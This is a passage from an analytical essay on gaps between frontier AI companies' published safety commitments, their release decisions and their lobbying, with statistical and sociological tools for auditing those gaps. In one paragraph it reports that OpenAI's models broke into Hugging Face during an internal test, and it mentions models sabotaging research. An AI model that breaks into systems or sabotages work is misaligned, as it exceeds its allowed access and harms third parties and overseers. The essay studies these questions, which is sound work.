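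At the time, OpenAI promised not to deploy High models without sufficient safeguards, and Anthropic still had its general promise to hold back. A New York bill would have made a similar promise binding on every large developer. Neither of the two surveys of company positions lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as a supporter. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised the bill. Trade associations representing Google and Meta opposed it, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that both companies had concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like this one. OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to match California's law rather than exceed it, according to Terms.Law (2026). Matching it would have meant dropping the ban on releases, because California's law has none. Hochul's amendments of March 2026 brought the two laws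 close together.

Of the cases in the record, this comes closest to a real gap between a central promise companies make to the public and what they ask of lawmakers. The companies could reply that a promise means something different once a court can enforce it. OpenAI's executives decide what "sufficiently minimize" means, whereas a New York judge would have decided what counts as an unreasonable risk, perhaps with hindsight after a disaster. That is a fair reason to ask for a clearer definition, but a weaker reason to prefer a law without the ban, especially for a company that wants the public to believe it would withhold the model anyway.

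### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, asks Congress to require published frameworks, yearly outside audits of whether companies follow them, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and enforceable penalties. It also goes further than SB 53 on the theft of model weights, by asking that companies report unauthorised access to sensitive weights whether or not anyone has been hurt.

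The blueprint's rules for releases are less demanding. The most capable models would have to be evaluated by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could recommend changes but "not approve or block deployments". If the Center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Yet OpenAI begins the document by arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

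These positions are compatible if governments write the standards and companies apply them. American car regulation works roughly like this. Carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, though the government can order a recall. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, contrasts the two proposals in its commentary on the blueprint. According to the critical survey, Anthropic had generally opposed regulation that went beyond transparency in 2025, so it too was asking for more than it had before.

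Both companies supported the Illinois law requiring yearly audits. Anthropic's head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, told *Politico* that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), praised California, New York and Illinois for passing laws with a common core and warned other states against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would make their laws differ.

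Lehane published that on 15 July. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development.

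The request would add duties in California that New York and Illinois lack, the kind of difference Lehane had warned about five weeks earlier. The incident is a good reason for the change. OpenAI's June blueprint had asked for reports only on incidents "involving deployed models". One of the two models in the break-in was unreleased and the break-in happened during a test, so a law written that way might not have covered it. OpenAI still defined the new duty narrowly. According to The Next Web, it would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Apparently, it would not cover a model that sabotaged research inside OpenAI.

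### Provision by provision

The table combines the two surveys with the companies' own documents. "None recorded" means that these sources give no position on that provision.

| Provision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Does so; urged California to harmonise its rules in 2025, asked for a federal duty in 2026 | Does so; supported the duty in SB 53 | Does so; its trade association opposed SB 53 unless amended | Does so; praised SB 53 after the legislature passed it, while its trade association opposed the bill unless amended |
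| Following it | Asked for enforceable penalties in 2026 | Supported the penalties in SB 53 | None recorded | None recorded |
| Outside audits | Opposed outside evaluations in SB 1047; supported yearly audits in 2026 | Promises a roughly yearly review of its procedures; supported the Illinois audits | Opposed SB 1047, which required audits | Lobbied against SB 1047, which required audits |
| Incident reports | Opposed them in SB 1047; asked for them in 2026 | Supported them in SB 53 | Its trade association warned that they could expose secrets or security flaws | None recorded |
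| Liability | Opposed "blanket safe harbors" in 2026 | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
| Federal pre-emption of state law | Supported it in 2025; in 2026, tied it to a federal framework | Opposed it in 2025 | Supported it alongside a light federal framework | Supported it in 2025 |

The record is thinnest on liability. OpenAI's blueprint would keep companies accountable for severe harms, but it doesn't specify who could sue, for what, or what they would have to prove. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint leaves liability as a single principle, even though liability is supposed to give the other duties their force.

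According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), Anthropic lobbied against an attempt that year to override state AI laws (federal pre-emption) through the budget legislation known as the "Big Beautiful Bill". When Anthropic later wrote that the federal government was the best place for such rules, the institute called this a departure from the company's earlier stance. The two positions are compatible, because a company can prefer a national law and still want states to act until Congress passes one.

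### Do the stated reasons fit?

The worry about conflicting laws has some basis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules take similar approaches but differ in scope, such as which companies and models they cover. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives 15 days, or 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can obey both laws by meeting whichever deadline is shorter, so the different deadlines add to its compliance burden but don't conflict.

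Some of the companies' requests fit poorly with this worry about conflicting state laws. In 2024, no other state had a comparable law for SB 1047 to conflict with. In August 2025, according to the critical survey, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws before Congress had passed adequate rules to replace them. A company that wanted one set of rules instead of several would have asked for the replacement first. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint fits the worry better, since it asks for pre-emption with a comprehensive federal framework "in place". Even so, Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while the Center might need years to develop the tests and certify the assessors that the federal system depends on. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that this could leave a period with no working rules.

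Rigidity explains Anthropic's record fairly well. Anthropic objected to prescriptive mandates in SB 1047 and then endorsed SB 53, which lets each company choose its own methods. Rigidity explains the opposition to SB 53 less well. The trade association TechNet, which represents Google, argued that the bill was too broad and that its disclosure rules could reveal trade secrets or make security flaws worse. The law California passed lets companies redact material to protect trade secrets or security.

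OpenAI made the cost argument in its 2025 letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". This argument does not fit the law as enacted, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It may have fitted earlier drafts better, since legislators were still amending the bill that September.

A company can also support regulation out of self-interest. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, who thinks OpenAI's August proposals could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI has already paid for much of the monitoring it wants California to require. The revenue threshold limits this advantage for now, and Kimura accepts that the protections may also be necessary.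 A company's shift from opposing a duty to requesting it therefore doesn't reveal its motive, but legislators can hold the company to its request.

### Trade associations and political money

A company can stay silent about a bill, or even speak favorably of it, while an association it funds opposes it. After SB 53 passed the legislature, Meta called it a step in the right direction with "areas for improvement". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents Meta, Google and Amazon, had taken the position "oppose unless amended". TechNet took the same position. A voter who read Meta's statement would have formed a different impression of what Meta wanted than a senator who read the association's letter.

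The association's position may not fully match Meta's, because associations settle on positions that many members can accept. The committee also cautioned that some groups may not have had time to respond to late amendments. Still, Meta could have publicly disagreed with its association. Three associations linked to Meta opposed the RAISE Act, and the Future of Life Institute treats this as opposition by Meta itself.

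Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, again outspending OpenAI. Its lobbyists worked on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

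These totals don't show what a company asked for. If Anthropic spent a dollar supporting a safety bill and Meta spent a dollar opposing it, both would count as money spent on AI policy.

The largest political sums have gone to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Organisers announced three in August and September 2025. Leading the Future, which involved OpenAI executives Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane, reportedly had more than $100 million. Meta reportedly gave tens of millions of dollars to each of the other two, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were associated with rival networks of super PACs.

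A super PAC connected to a company's executives is harder to attribute to the company than an official letter. But Lehane helped with Leading the Future and also wrote OpenAI's statement supporting state safety laws, so anyone comparing OpenAI's promises with its politics would want to know which candidates the group supported and how they voted on those laws.

### The advocacy clause in Anthropic's policy

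Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is unusual in connecting lobbying to decisions about models. One clause applies when a Risk Report relies partly on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high. Anthropic must then explain in the report how it tried to alert the public and promote suitable regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

The clause follows from Anthropic's own argument. The company says it can't hold back alone because careless rivals would set the pace. A law that bound everyone would solve that problem, so a company that relied on the argument while fighting such a law would help preserve its own excuse. The policy also calls its industry-wide recommendations a "north star" for Anthropic's public policy work. It suggests the best way to carry them out is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments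 are adequate. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a government power to block releases is consistent with that.

The clause has gaps as a check on lobbying. It requires Anthropic to report what it did to encourage regulation, but it doesn't mention bills that Anthropic opposed or amendments that weakened them. If the clause had applied in 2024, Anthropic could have reported its qualified letter about SB 1047 and left out the changes it had asked for first. The clause also doesn't mention trade associations or political donations. Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high enough for the clause to apply.

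### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

InfluenceMap, a think tank, has compared companies' climate pledges with their lobbying since 2015. By September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations. Its analysts collect public evidence, including websites, responses to government consultations, chief executives' statements, financial filings, press reports and documents from freedom of information requests. They sort this evidence by policy, such as carbon taxes or renewable energy, and score each item against an outside benchmark.

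InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes four main results for each company.

- The Organisation Score, from 0 to 100, measures how far the company's own lobbying supports policies consistent with the Paris Agreement on climate change. A score above 75 indicates broad support, and one below 50 indicates growing conflict with those policies.
- The Relationship Score applies the same scale to the company's trade associations. An association counts for more if the company has a seat on its board.
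- The Performance Band combines the two into a grade from A+ to F.
- Engagement Intensity measures how actively the company lobbies, regardless of which side it takes. A score above 25 means that it is highly active.

InfluenceMap takes its benchmarks from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and from governments' own plans for meeting the Paris Agreement, so it doesn't have to decide for itself which climate policy is best.

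InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) applied the method to almost 300 large companies. It classed a company as at risk of "net zero greenwash" if the company had announced a net zero or similar target but its grade was C or lower. It found 58 per cent at risk, including 21.5 per cent at significant risk because their grades were D or worse. The analysts also compared the number of web pages on which each company used net zero terms with its lobbying score. The correlation was only 0.11, so differences in lobbying would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in how much companies talked about net zero.

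InfluenceMap acknowledges that it can't observe private meetings and doesn't measure whether a company changed a particular law.

### Existing studies of AI lobbying, and what they lack

The closest equivalent for AI is one of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers companies' engagement with safety regulation. The institute concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, but the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. The institute stopped collecting evidence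 on 3 June, the day after OpenAI published its blueprint, so the grades can't reflect what OpenAI asked for later that summer.

Two other studies cover lobbying and public comments, but neither compares a company's requests with its promises. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* analysed five years of federal disclosures and found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of the total, had worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. Most of them represented corporate interests. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American regulations and extracted the evidence commenters cited. They were testing the fear that companies capture regulators by controlling the information regulators receive, and found that the comments didn't fit that account neatly.

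An AI version of InfluenceMap would need a benchmark. Governments have agreed on a temperature goal for the climate but have no comparable goal for AI risk, and experts disagree about which laws would help. Analysts could instead compare each company's lobbying with its own published commitments, which would measure the lobbying gap directly. But a company that promised nothing and opposed every bill would then look consistent, so the index would need a second score for how much each company had promised.

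It would also need rules for classifying ambiguous evidence, since careful observers have already disagreed about OpenAI's letter on SB 53 and Anthropic's on SB 1047. Analysts would have to record the date and the version of the bill, because a company that opposed New York's ban on releases might have supported the amended law three months later. There are only a handful of leading developers, so a correlation like InfluenceMap's would mean little. Publishing each promise beside the matching request, with the company's reasons for any difference, would be more useful.

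## Do the differences form a pattern?

OpenAI launched a model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require, xAI released one that failed the company's own honesty test, and Anthropic withdrew its general promise to hold back. These cases could be unrelated, but if they form a pattern, outsiders should trust the next promise less.

There is fairly good evidence that leading companies have weakened their promises to pause as keeping those promises became more likely to require a sacrifice. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that companies usually decide more leniently than their published rules suggest, because nobody has a representative sample of their decisions.

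### What would count as a pattern

The differences are systematic if four things are true of them.

- Most of them favour release. The company releases a model sooner, or with fewer safeguards, than a careful reader of its published rules would expect.
- They grow with the cost of compliance. A company might reliably publish its test results, for example, but bend the rules that would delay a launch.
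- They recur at several companies, so one chief executive's temperament can't explain them.
- They appear in lobbying as well as in practice. Companies that find a rule burdensome also ask lawmakers not to impose it.

None of this requires a plan, since managers at different companies may respond to the same pressure in the same way. The result would be one of the strategies Dan-Cohen describes, though no one would have chosen it.

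Careless drafting could produce a similar record. A clause written in a hurry can cover a case that nobody had in mind. Such mistakes should make a rule too loose about as often as they make it too strict, but only the strict ones lead the company to break it. If Larkfield's lawyers write that outside experts "may" test a model when they meant "must", the staff will go on hiring experts and nobody will notice. If the lawyers accidentally require outside tests for a spelling checker, Larkfield will break the rule within weeks. So a company with sloppy lawyers and no bad intentions would still depart from its rules mostly in favor of release.

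The company may also be changing its rules because it is honestly learning about the danger. If so, the changes should follow new evidence, and some of them should make the rules stricter.

The public record may also be skewed, since watchdogs look for broken promises and companies announce their own caution. Neither has much reason to report a routine decision that followed the rules.

### Nine departures out of ten

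Suppose a researcher collects ten known departures from published rules and finds that nine were looser than the rule and one was stricter. A sign test gives the probability of finding nine or more looser departures if each were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. There are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely combinations. Ten of them have exactly nine looser departures and one has ten, so the probability is 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent. Most researchers would conclude that the departures lean towards looseness.

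That conclusion depends on having a fair sample of departures. Suppose instead that companies depart from their rules equally often in both directions, but that a loose departure is nine times as likely to become public. On average, nine-tenths of the known departures will then be loose. The probability of finding at least nine in a sample of ten becomes

10 × 0.9^9 × 0.1 + 0.9^10 ≈ 0.74.

A result that seemed to have a 1 per cent chance now has a 74 per cent chance, even though the companies in this example have no bias. If loose departures were only three times as likely to become public, the chance would still be 24 per cent.

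The test also assumes that the departures are independent. OpenAI loosened three parts of its framework on a single day in April 2025, and counting those as three coin tosses exaggerates the evidence. If the researcher's ten departures came from only four decisions, and all four were on balance looser, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 6 per cent.

This problem affects real lists too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, tabulated seven changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made to their frameworks in 2025. All seven weakened a commitment. For example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and Google stopped naming the three councils that reviewed its safety decisions. If each change were equally likely to weaken or strengthen a commitment, the probability that all seven would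 weaken one is 1/128, or 0.8 per cent. But SaferAI compiled the list to show that commitments had weakened, and it left out the threshold for harmful manipulation that Google added in the same revision. With that change included, the probability of at least seven weakenings in eight changes is 3.5 per cent.

The pattern is less certain in a longer list of changes. Of fifteen notable changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made between October 2024 and July 2026, eleven loosened a rule and four tightened one. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten a rule, the probability of eleven or more loosenings would be 5.9 per cent. The list could reasonably include two more tightenings by Google, a section on deceptive models and a lower tier of thresholds, which would raise that probability to 17 per cent. Careful people could therefore disagree about whether the changes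 lean in one direction because they had listed different changes.

### Studies that choose their questions first

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding what to check before looking at the results, then checking it at every company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for eight promises that companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. SaferAI used it for the wording of safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute uses it twice a year for companies' safety practices in general.

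| | White House promises | Framework ratings | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded by experts |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications up to December 2024 | The frameworks alone | Public record and company surveys up to June 2026 |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
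| Median score | 50% | 18% | D- |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

Wang and colleagues turned companies' promises to the White House into questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently answered all 480 questions and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest. The companies' average score was 53 per cent.

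The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each satisfying two of the three questions. The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but only 17 per cent fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, not that they found the company had broken its promise. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything. Companies also have good reason to be discreet about how they protect their weights. Wang and colleagues also point out that some of the companies that signed hardly develop models.

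Some of the scores are probably too generous. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the questions about watermarking, which helped raise the average for that promise to 92 per cent. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child abuse material.

The scores for outside reporting of flaws are harder to excuse. The companies had promised rewards, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses in their systems, but half of them scored zero. Secrecy can't explain this, because people outside the company have to know about a reward for it to encourage them to report flaws.

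SaferAI instead measured how much a company commits to on paper. Its researchers took most of their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored vague phrases such as "may consider" lower than firm promises. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

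A high score here is weak evidence of how a company behaves. The researchers acknowledge that a careful company with a thin document could rank below a careless one with an impressive document. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. The rankings also depend on what the raters count. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, but well behind it in the Future of Life Institute's index.

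That index combines documents, test results, incidents and lobbying. Its reviewers could weight each indicator as they saw fit, so a low grade might reflect weak promises, poor conduct or a lack of disclosure. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The finding is the best evidence that the differences recur across companies, but the four did not retreat equally far. Anthropic gave up a general promise, whereas OpenAI kept its rule about halting development and added an exception for when rivals are careless.

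None of these studies compares a company's rules with a full set of its decisions, so none can show whether decisions lean towards release. They offer some evidence on whether companies keep burdensome commitments less often. All sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. But half the companies had apparently failed to set up a reward scheme for outside researchers, and neglect explains this better than expense, because such a scheme costs little compared with training a model.

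In SaferAI's ratings, a company outside the leading five received the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall, though SaferAI had helped it write its framework. The researchers suggest that ambitious promises may be easier for companies that face less pressure to carry them out. A company whose models are years away from a threshold gives up almost nothing by promising to pause there.

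### Why companies' words and actions might separate

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's policies and its daily work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them to. The people doing the work face other demands, so the organisation keeps the structure for show while they work differently. Outsiders often help by not looking closely. If safety frameworks are decoupled in this way, they will probably resemble one another more than the companies' practices do, and the companies will probably avoid inspection.

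This account leaves open whether anyone means to deceive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied how 17 multinational corporations carried out their social responsibility policies. The researchers grouped companies of similar size in the same industry, choosing some that followed their policies and some that mostly didn't, and interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders.

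They found that decoupling happened in two ways. Managers separated policy from practice deliberately when outsiders couldn't see into the company and compliance seemed to be against the managers' interests. Policy and practice could also separate unintentionally when outsiders wanted incompatible things, because managers disagreed about what to do and different parts of the company found different answers. AI companies meet both conditions. Outsiders see little of their internal tests, and customers, investors, safety researchers and governments want different things from them.

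Decoupling need not be permanent. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in industry, describes how employees can narrow the gap by acting on values that their company adopted mainly for appearance. A tester at Larkfield who objects to a launch has a stronger case if she can cite a published promise, even if the executives never expected anyone to take it seriously.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell describe a different gap in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, which they call a gap between means and ends. An organisation can follow its policy faithfully without getting any closer to the policy's goal. For example, Larkfield might hire outside experts to test every model and wait for every report, even though the test has little to do with how criminals use the model. Its published and internal rules would match, but nobody would be safer. Bromley and Powell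 expect such organisations to become more complex, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) considers AI ethics programmes a good candidate for this kind of decoupling, because it is unclear whether companies connect their principles and toolkits to any concrete outcome.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens after a vague law is passed. When the United States banned discrimination at work, employers set up equal opportunity offices and wrote grievance procedures. These showed that the employer was paying attention to the law, whether or not they changed who was hired and promoted. Over time, judges began to treat them as evidence of compliance. If Edelman's account of symbolic compliance applies to AI companies, they will respond to a vague safety law by producing the documents it mentions, and regulators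 will gradually accept those documents in place of the result the law was meant to achieve.

Nils Brunsson, a Swedish scholar of organisations, went further with his idea of organised hypocrisy. An organisation that faces conflicting demands can satisfy one group with words and another with actions. The words make it easier to act in the opposite way, because they have already satisfied the people who would have objected. Under simple decoupling, an outsider can infer little about what a company does from what it says. If Brunsson is right, an outsider should expect a company that talks a great deal about safety to do somewhat less about it.

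Economists have an explanation, called time inconsistency, that doesn't assume the companies are insincere. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott pointed out in 1977 that a plan can be best when a government announces it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government may sincerely say that it won't build flood defences for people who settle on a flood plain, but once they have settled there, it will want to protect them. Some invented figures show how the same problem could affect a sincere AI company.

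Suppose Larkfield can gain $20 million by promising to pause if a model reaches a certain threshold, because the promise attracts customers and staff. A pause would cost $60 million, but the executives think there is only a one in five chance of needing one. The expected cost is $12 million, so the promise looks worthwhile. Two years later, a model reaches the threshold. Larkfield already has the $20 million, and breaking the promise would lose it $25 million in trust, which is less than the $60 million a pause would cost, so it rewrites the promise. The executives were sincere when they made it, and they have not learned that the danger is any smaller.

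Much of the cost of pausing comes from competition. If every rival had to stop too, Larkfield would lose few customers, and pausing might cost only $15 million. Keeping the promise would then cost less than breaking it. So if time inconsistency is the main cause, we should expect companies to weaken their promises as models approach the thresholds, make them conditional on what rivals do, and ask for laws that bind everyone.

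### Which predictions the evidence can test

Companies seem to avoid some kinds of inspection, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. In SaferAI's ratings, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and none contained a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. But G42 committed to a yearly external audit and Anthropic to a roughly yearly outside review of its procedures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory audits in Illinois. A defender of the theory could reply that a check on procedures is partly for show, but that reply would be more convincing if the theory predicted which inspections companies would welcome.

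The evidence for organised hypocrisy is thin. The Future of Life Institute found that some leaders' reassuring messages did not match their companies' conduct, which fits the theory. But companies that promise more also tend to get better grades. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both SaferAI's ratings and the institute's index, while Mistral had published no framework and came last in the index. Some of this agreement is automatic, since the institute's reviewers also grade frameworks. Still, if strong promises usually made weak action easier, the companies that promise most should do worse than this. InfluenceMap's climate study found that companies' talk about net zero was almost unrelated to their lobbying, which also fits simple decoupling better than hypocrisy.

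Time inconsistency explains the weakened pledges to pause fairly well. Companies made them when dangerous models were far off and loosened them as those models came closer. Several companies also made their rules depend on competitors, as this theory predicts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google included clauses that do this. SaferAI found that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a Meta model could stay below the threshold because a rival's model was equally dangerous.

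It is difficult to rule out that companies changed their rules because of what they honestly learned, since they learn most about a danger just as the rule against it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's retreat is a clearer case of time inconsistency than most, because the company could have made the same argument about careless rivals in 2023. But OpenAI's partial pause over Astra and Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 count against a simple version of time inconsistency. Executives may overestimate the harm a pause would do to their company, or underestimate the harm of breaking a promise.

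Lobbying helps distinguish these explanations. A company that keeps its framework for show should resist any law that would make it binding, while one that sincerely wants to hold back but can't do so alone should ask for such a law. OpenAI's record fits the first description in 2024 and comes closer to the second in 2026. Anthropic has mostly fitted the second, apart from its policy chief's criticism of New York's original bill. Google and Meta opposed or tried to soften most of the safety bills on which they took a position. The fourth part of the pattern, that companies resist the same burden in practice and in law, therefore holds for some companies and periods but not the whole industry.

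Bromley and Powell's predictions are harder to test. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and both it and OpenAI now maintain two frameworks. This looks like the constant reform and growing complexity they predict, but fast technical progress and new laws would have the same effect. A better test would be whether companies had moved money and staff from safety research to paperwork, but they don't publish figures that would show this.

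Half of Edelman's prediction has come true, since Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote new documents to satisfy California's law. The other half, about how judges and regulators will treat those documents, will take years of cases to test. The Illinois audits may provide an early answer from 2028.

Public documents are least useful for telling deception from confusion. Outsiders still can't tell, for instance, whether OpenAI's reading of its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex was an honest mistake or an excuse. Crilly and colleagues could tell such cases apart because executives gave them access and answered their questions.

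## How could an auditor detect a difference?

An auditor with the kind of access that Crilly and colleagues had could settle disputes that outsiders cannot. For example, dated messages and meeting notes would probably show when OpenAI adopted the interpretation of its framework that it relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex.

No AI company seems to have published an audit comparing its unpublished rules with its framework. But auditors in finance and computer security already use most of the methods such an audit would need, and outside reviewers have tried some of them at Anthropic.

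### Five steps

| Step | What the auditor does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns the published text into statements that evidence could contradict | Promises too vague to test |
| 2 | Obtains internal policies and compares them with those statements | Text gaps |
| 3 | Follows selected release decisions through their records | Practice gaps |
| 4 | Interviews staff separately from executives | Unwritten rules, and departures missing from the records |
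| 5 | Looks for the rule that best explains the pattern of decisions | Habits that have become internal rules |

Suppose an auditor visits Larkfield, whose framework promises that outside experts will test the safeguards on any model that reaches the biology threshold, and that the company will wait for them to finish before releasing the model. She can turn this into three statements to check: someone tested the safeguards, that person didn't work for Larkfield, and the final report is dated before the release. She should write these down before she reads anything internal, because once she knows what Larkfield's staff mean by "outside experts", their interpretation may start to seem natural.

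Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest a more formal version of this step, which they call a control framework. The company or a firm it hires lists what must be true for each promise to hold, then the specific practices, or controls, that would make it true. In their example, the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, and the controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing the possible threats every three months. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

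Controls are much easier to check than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", but whoever writes the controls can change the promise. If Larkfield's staff reduce the promise of outside testing to the control "a testing report is on file", a report by colleagues from another department will pass. The auditor should therefore check the controls against her own three statements. Some promises are too vague for either method, and Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should say so in her report instead of awarding a pass.

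Next she asks for the internal documents: test protocols, launch checklists, committee charters, and messages in which someone decided what a phrase meant. There she would find Larkfield's instruction about using colleagues when outside experts are busy, even if nobody had yet used it. The edit history would also show whether the instruction was written before the launch it was used to justify.

The auditor looks for practice gaps by following individual decisions from the first test to the release. She notes who ran each test, the results, who recommended what, and what the executives knew when they decided. Records made at the time are better evidence than a summary Larkfield prepares for her. She also needs a complete list of decisions, including those about models used only inside the company and those in which staff found that a model was below a threshold.

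In interviews, an auditor will learn more from a specific question than from asking whether the company follows its framework. She might ask everyone what happens if the outside testers are a week late. If a vice-president answers that Larkfield waits, and three testers answer that someone from another department steps in, then either the testers follow an unwritten rule or the vice-president doesn't know how the work is done.

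According to Homewood and colleagues, employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior management. Employees may also stay silent because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. One study the paper cites found that people may lie as a group when they share a reward, and a rising share price is such a reward. Private interviews and anonymous surveys reduce the problem. Interviewing many people also makes it harder for executives to guess who said what.

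The last step follows Dan-Cohen's remark that outsiders could guess officials' rules from what happens. Suppose Larkfield made twelve releases, cut the outside tests short for three of them, and faced a rival's launch announcement in the week before four of them. All three releases with shortened tests are among those four. There are 220 ways to choose three releases out of twelve, and only four of them include only releases that followed an announcement. If the announcements had no effect, the chance of this pattern would be 4/220, or 1.8 per cent.

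This suggests an unwritten working rule. But an auditor who tried twenty unrelated explanations, each with the same 1.8 per cent chance of fitting by luck, would have a 31 per cent chance of finding at least one that fitted. She should go back to the people she interviewed and ask them about the pattern.

These steps can reveal a gap between a company's public positions and its lobbying only if the auditor also collects what the company tells lawmakers. She would have to compare its speeches and published recommendations with its letters, proposed amendments and instructions to lobbyists. Homewood and colleagues' long list of possible evidence includes emails, system logs and the models themselves, but no lobbying records.

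### How many decisions should an auditor check?

An auditor can't read the file on every small decision, such as whether to give a particular laboratory access to a model without the usual filters. Suppose Larkfield makes thousands of these decisions and departs from its rule in 10 per cent of them. If she picks decisions at random, each has a 90 per cent chance of following the rule, so the chance that a sample of *n* contains no departure is 0.9^*n*. This first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 29, where it is 4.7 per cent, so she needs to check 29 decisions to have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a departure.

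A clean sample of 29 decisions is weak evidence that Larkfield never departs from its rule. If it did so in 2 per cent of decisions, the auditor would find no departures in a sample that size 56 per cent of the time. She would need 149 decisions for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Missing a rare departure could matter a great deal if it gave the wrong person access.

Major releases are few, so the arithmetic is different. Suppose Larkfield releases twelve models in a year, two of them in breach of its framework, and the auditor checks six. The chance that she misses both is

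(6 × 5) / (12 × 11) ≈ 0.23.

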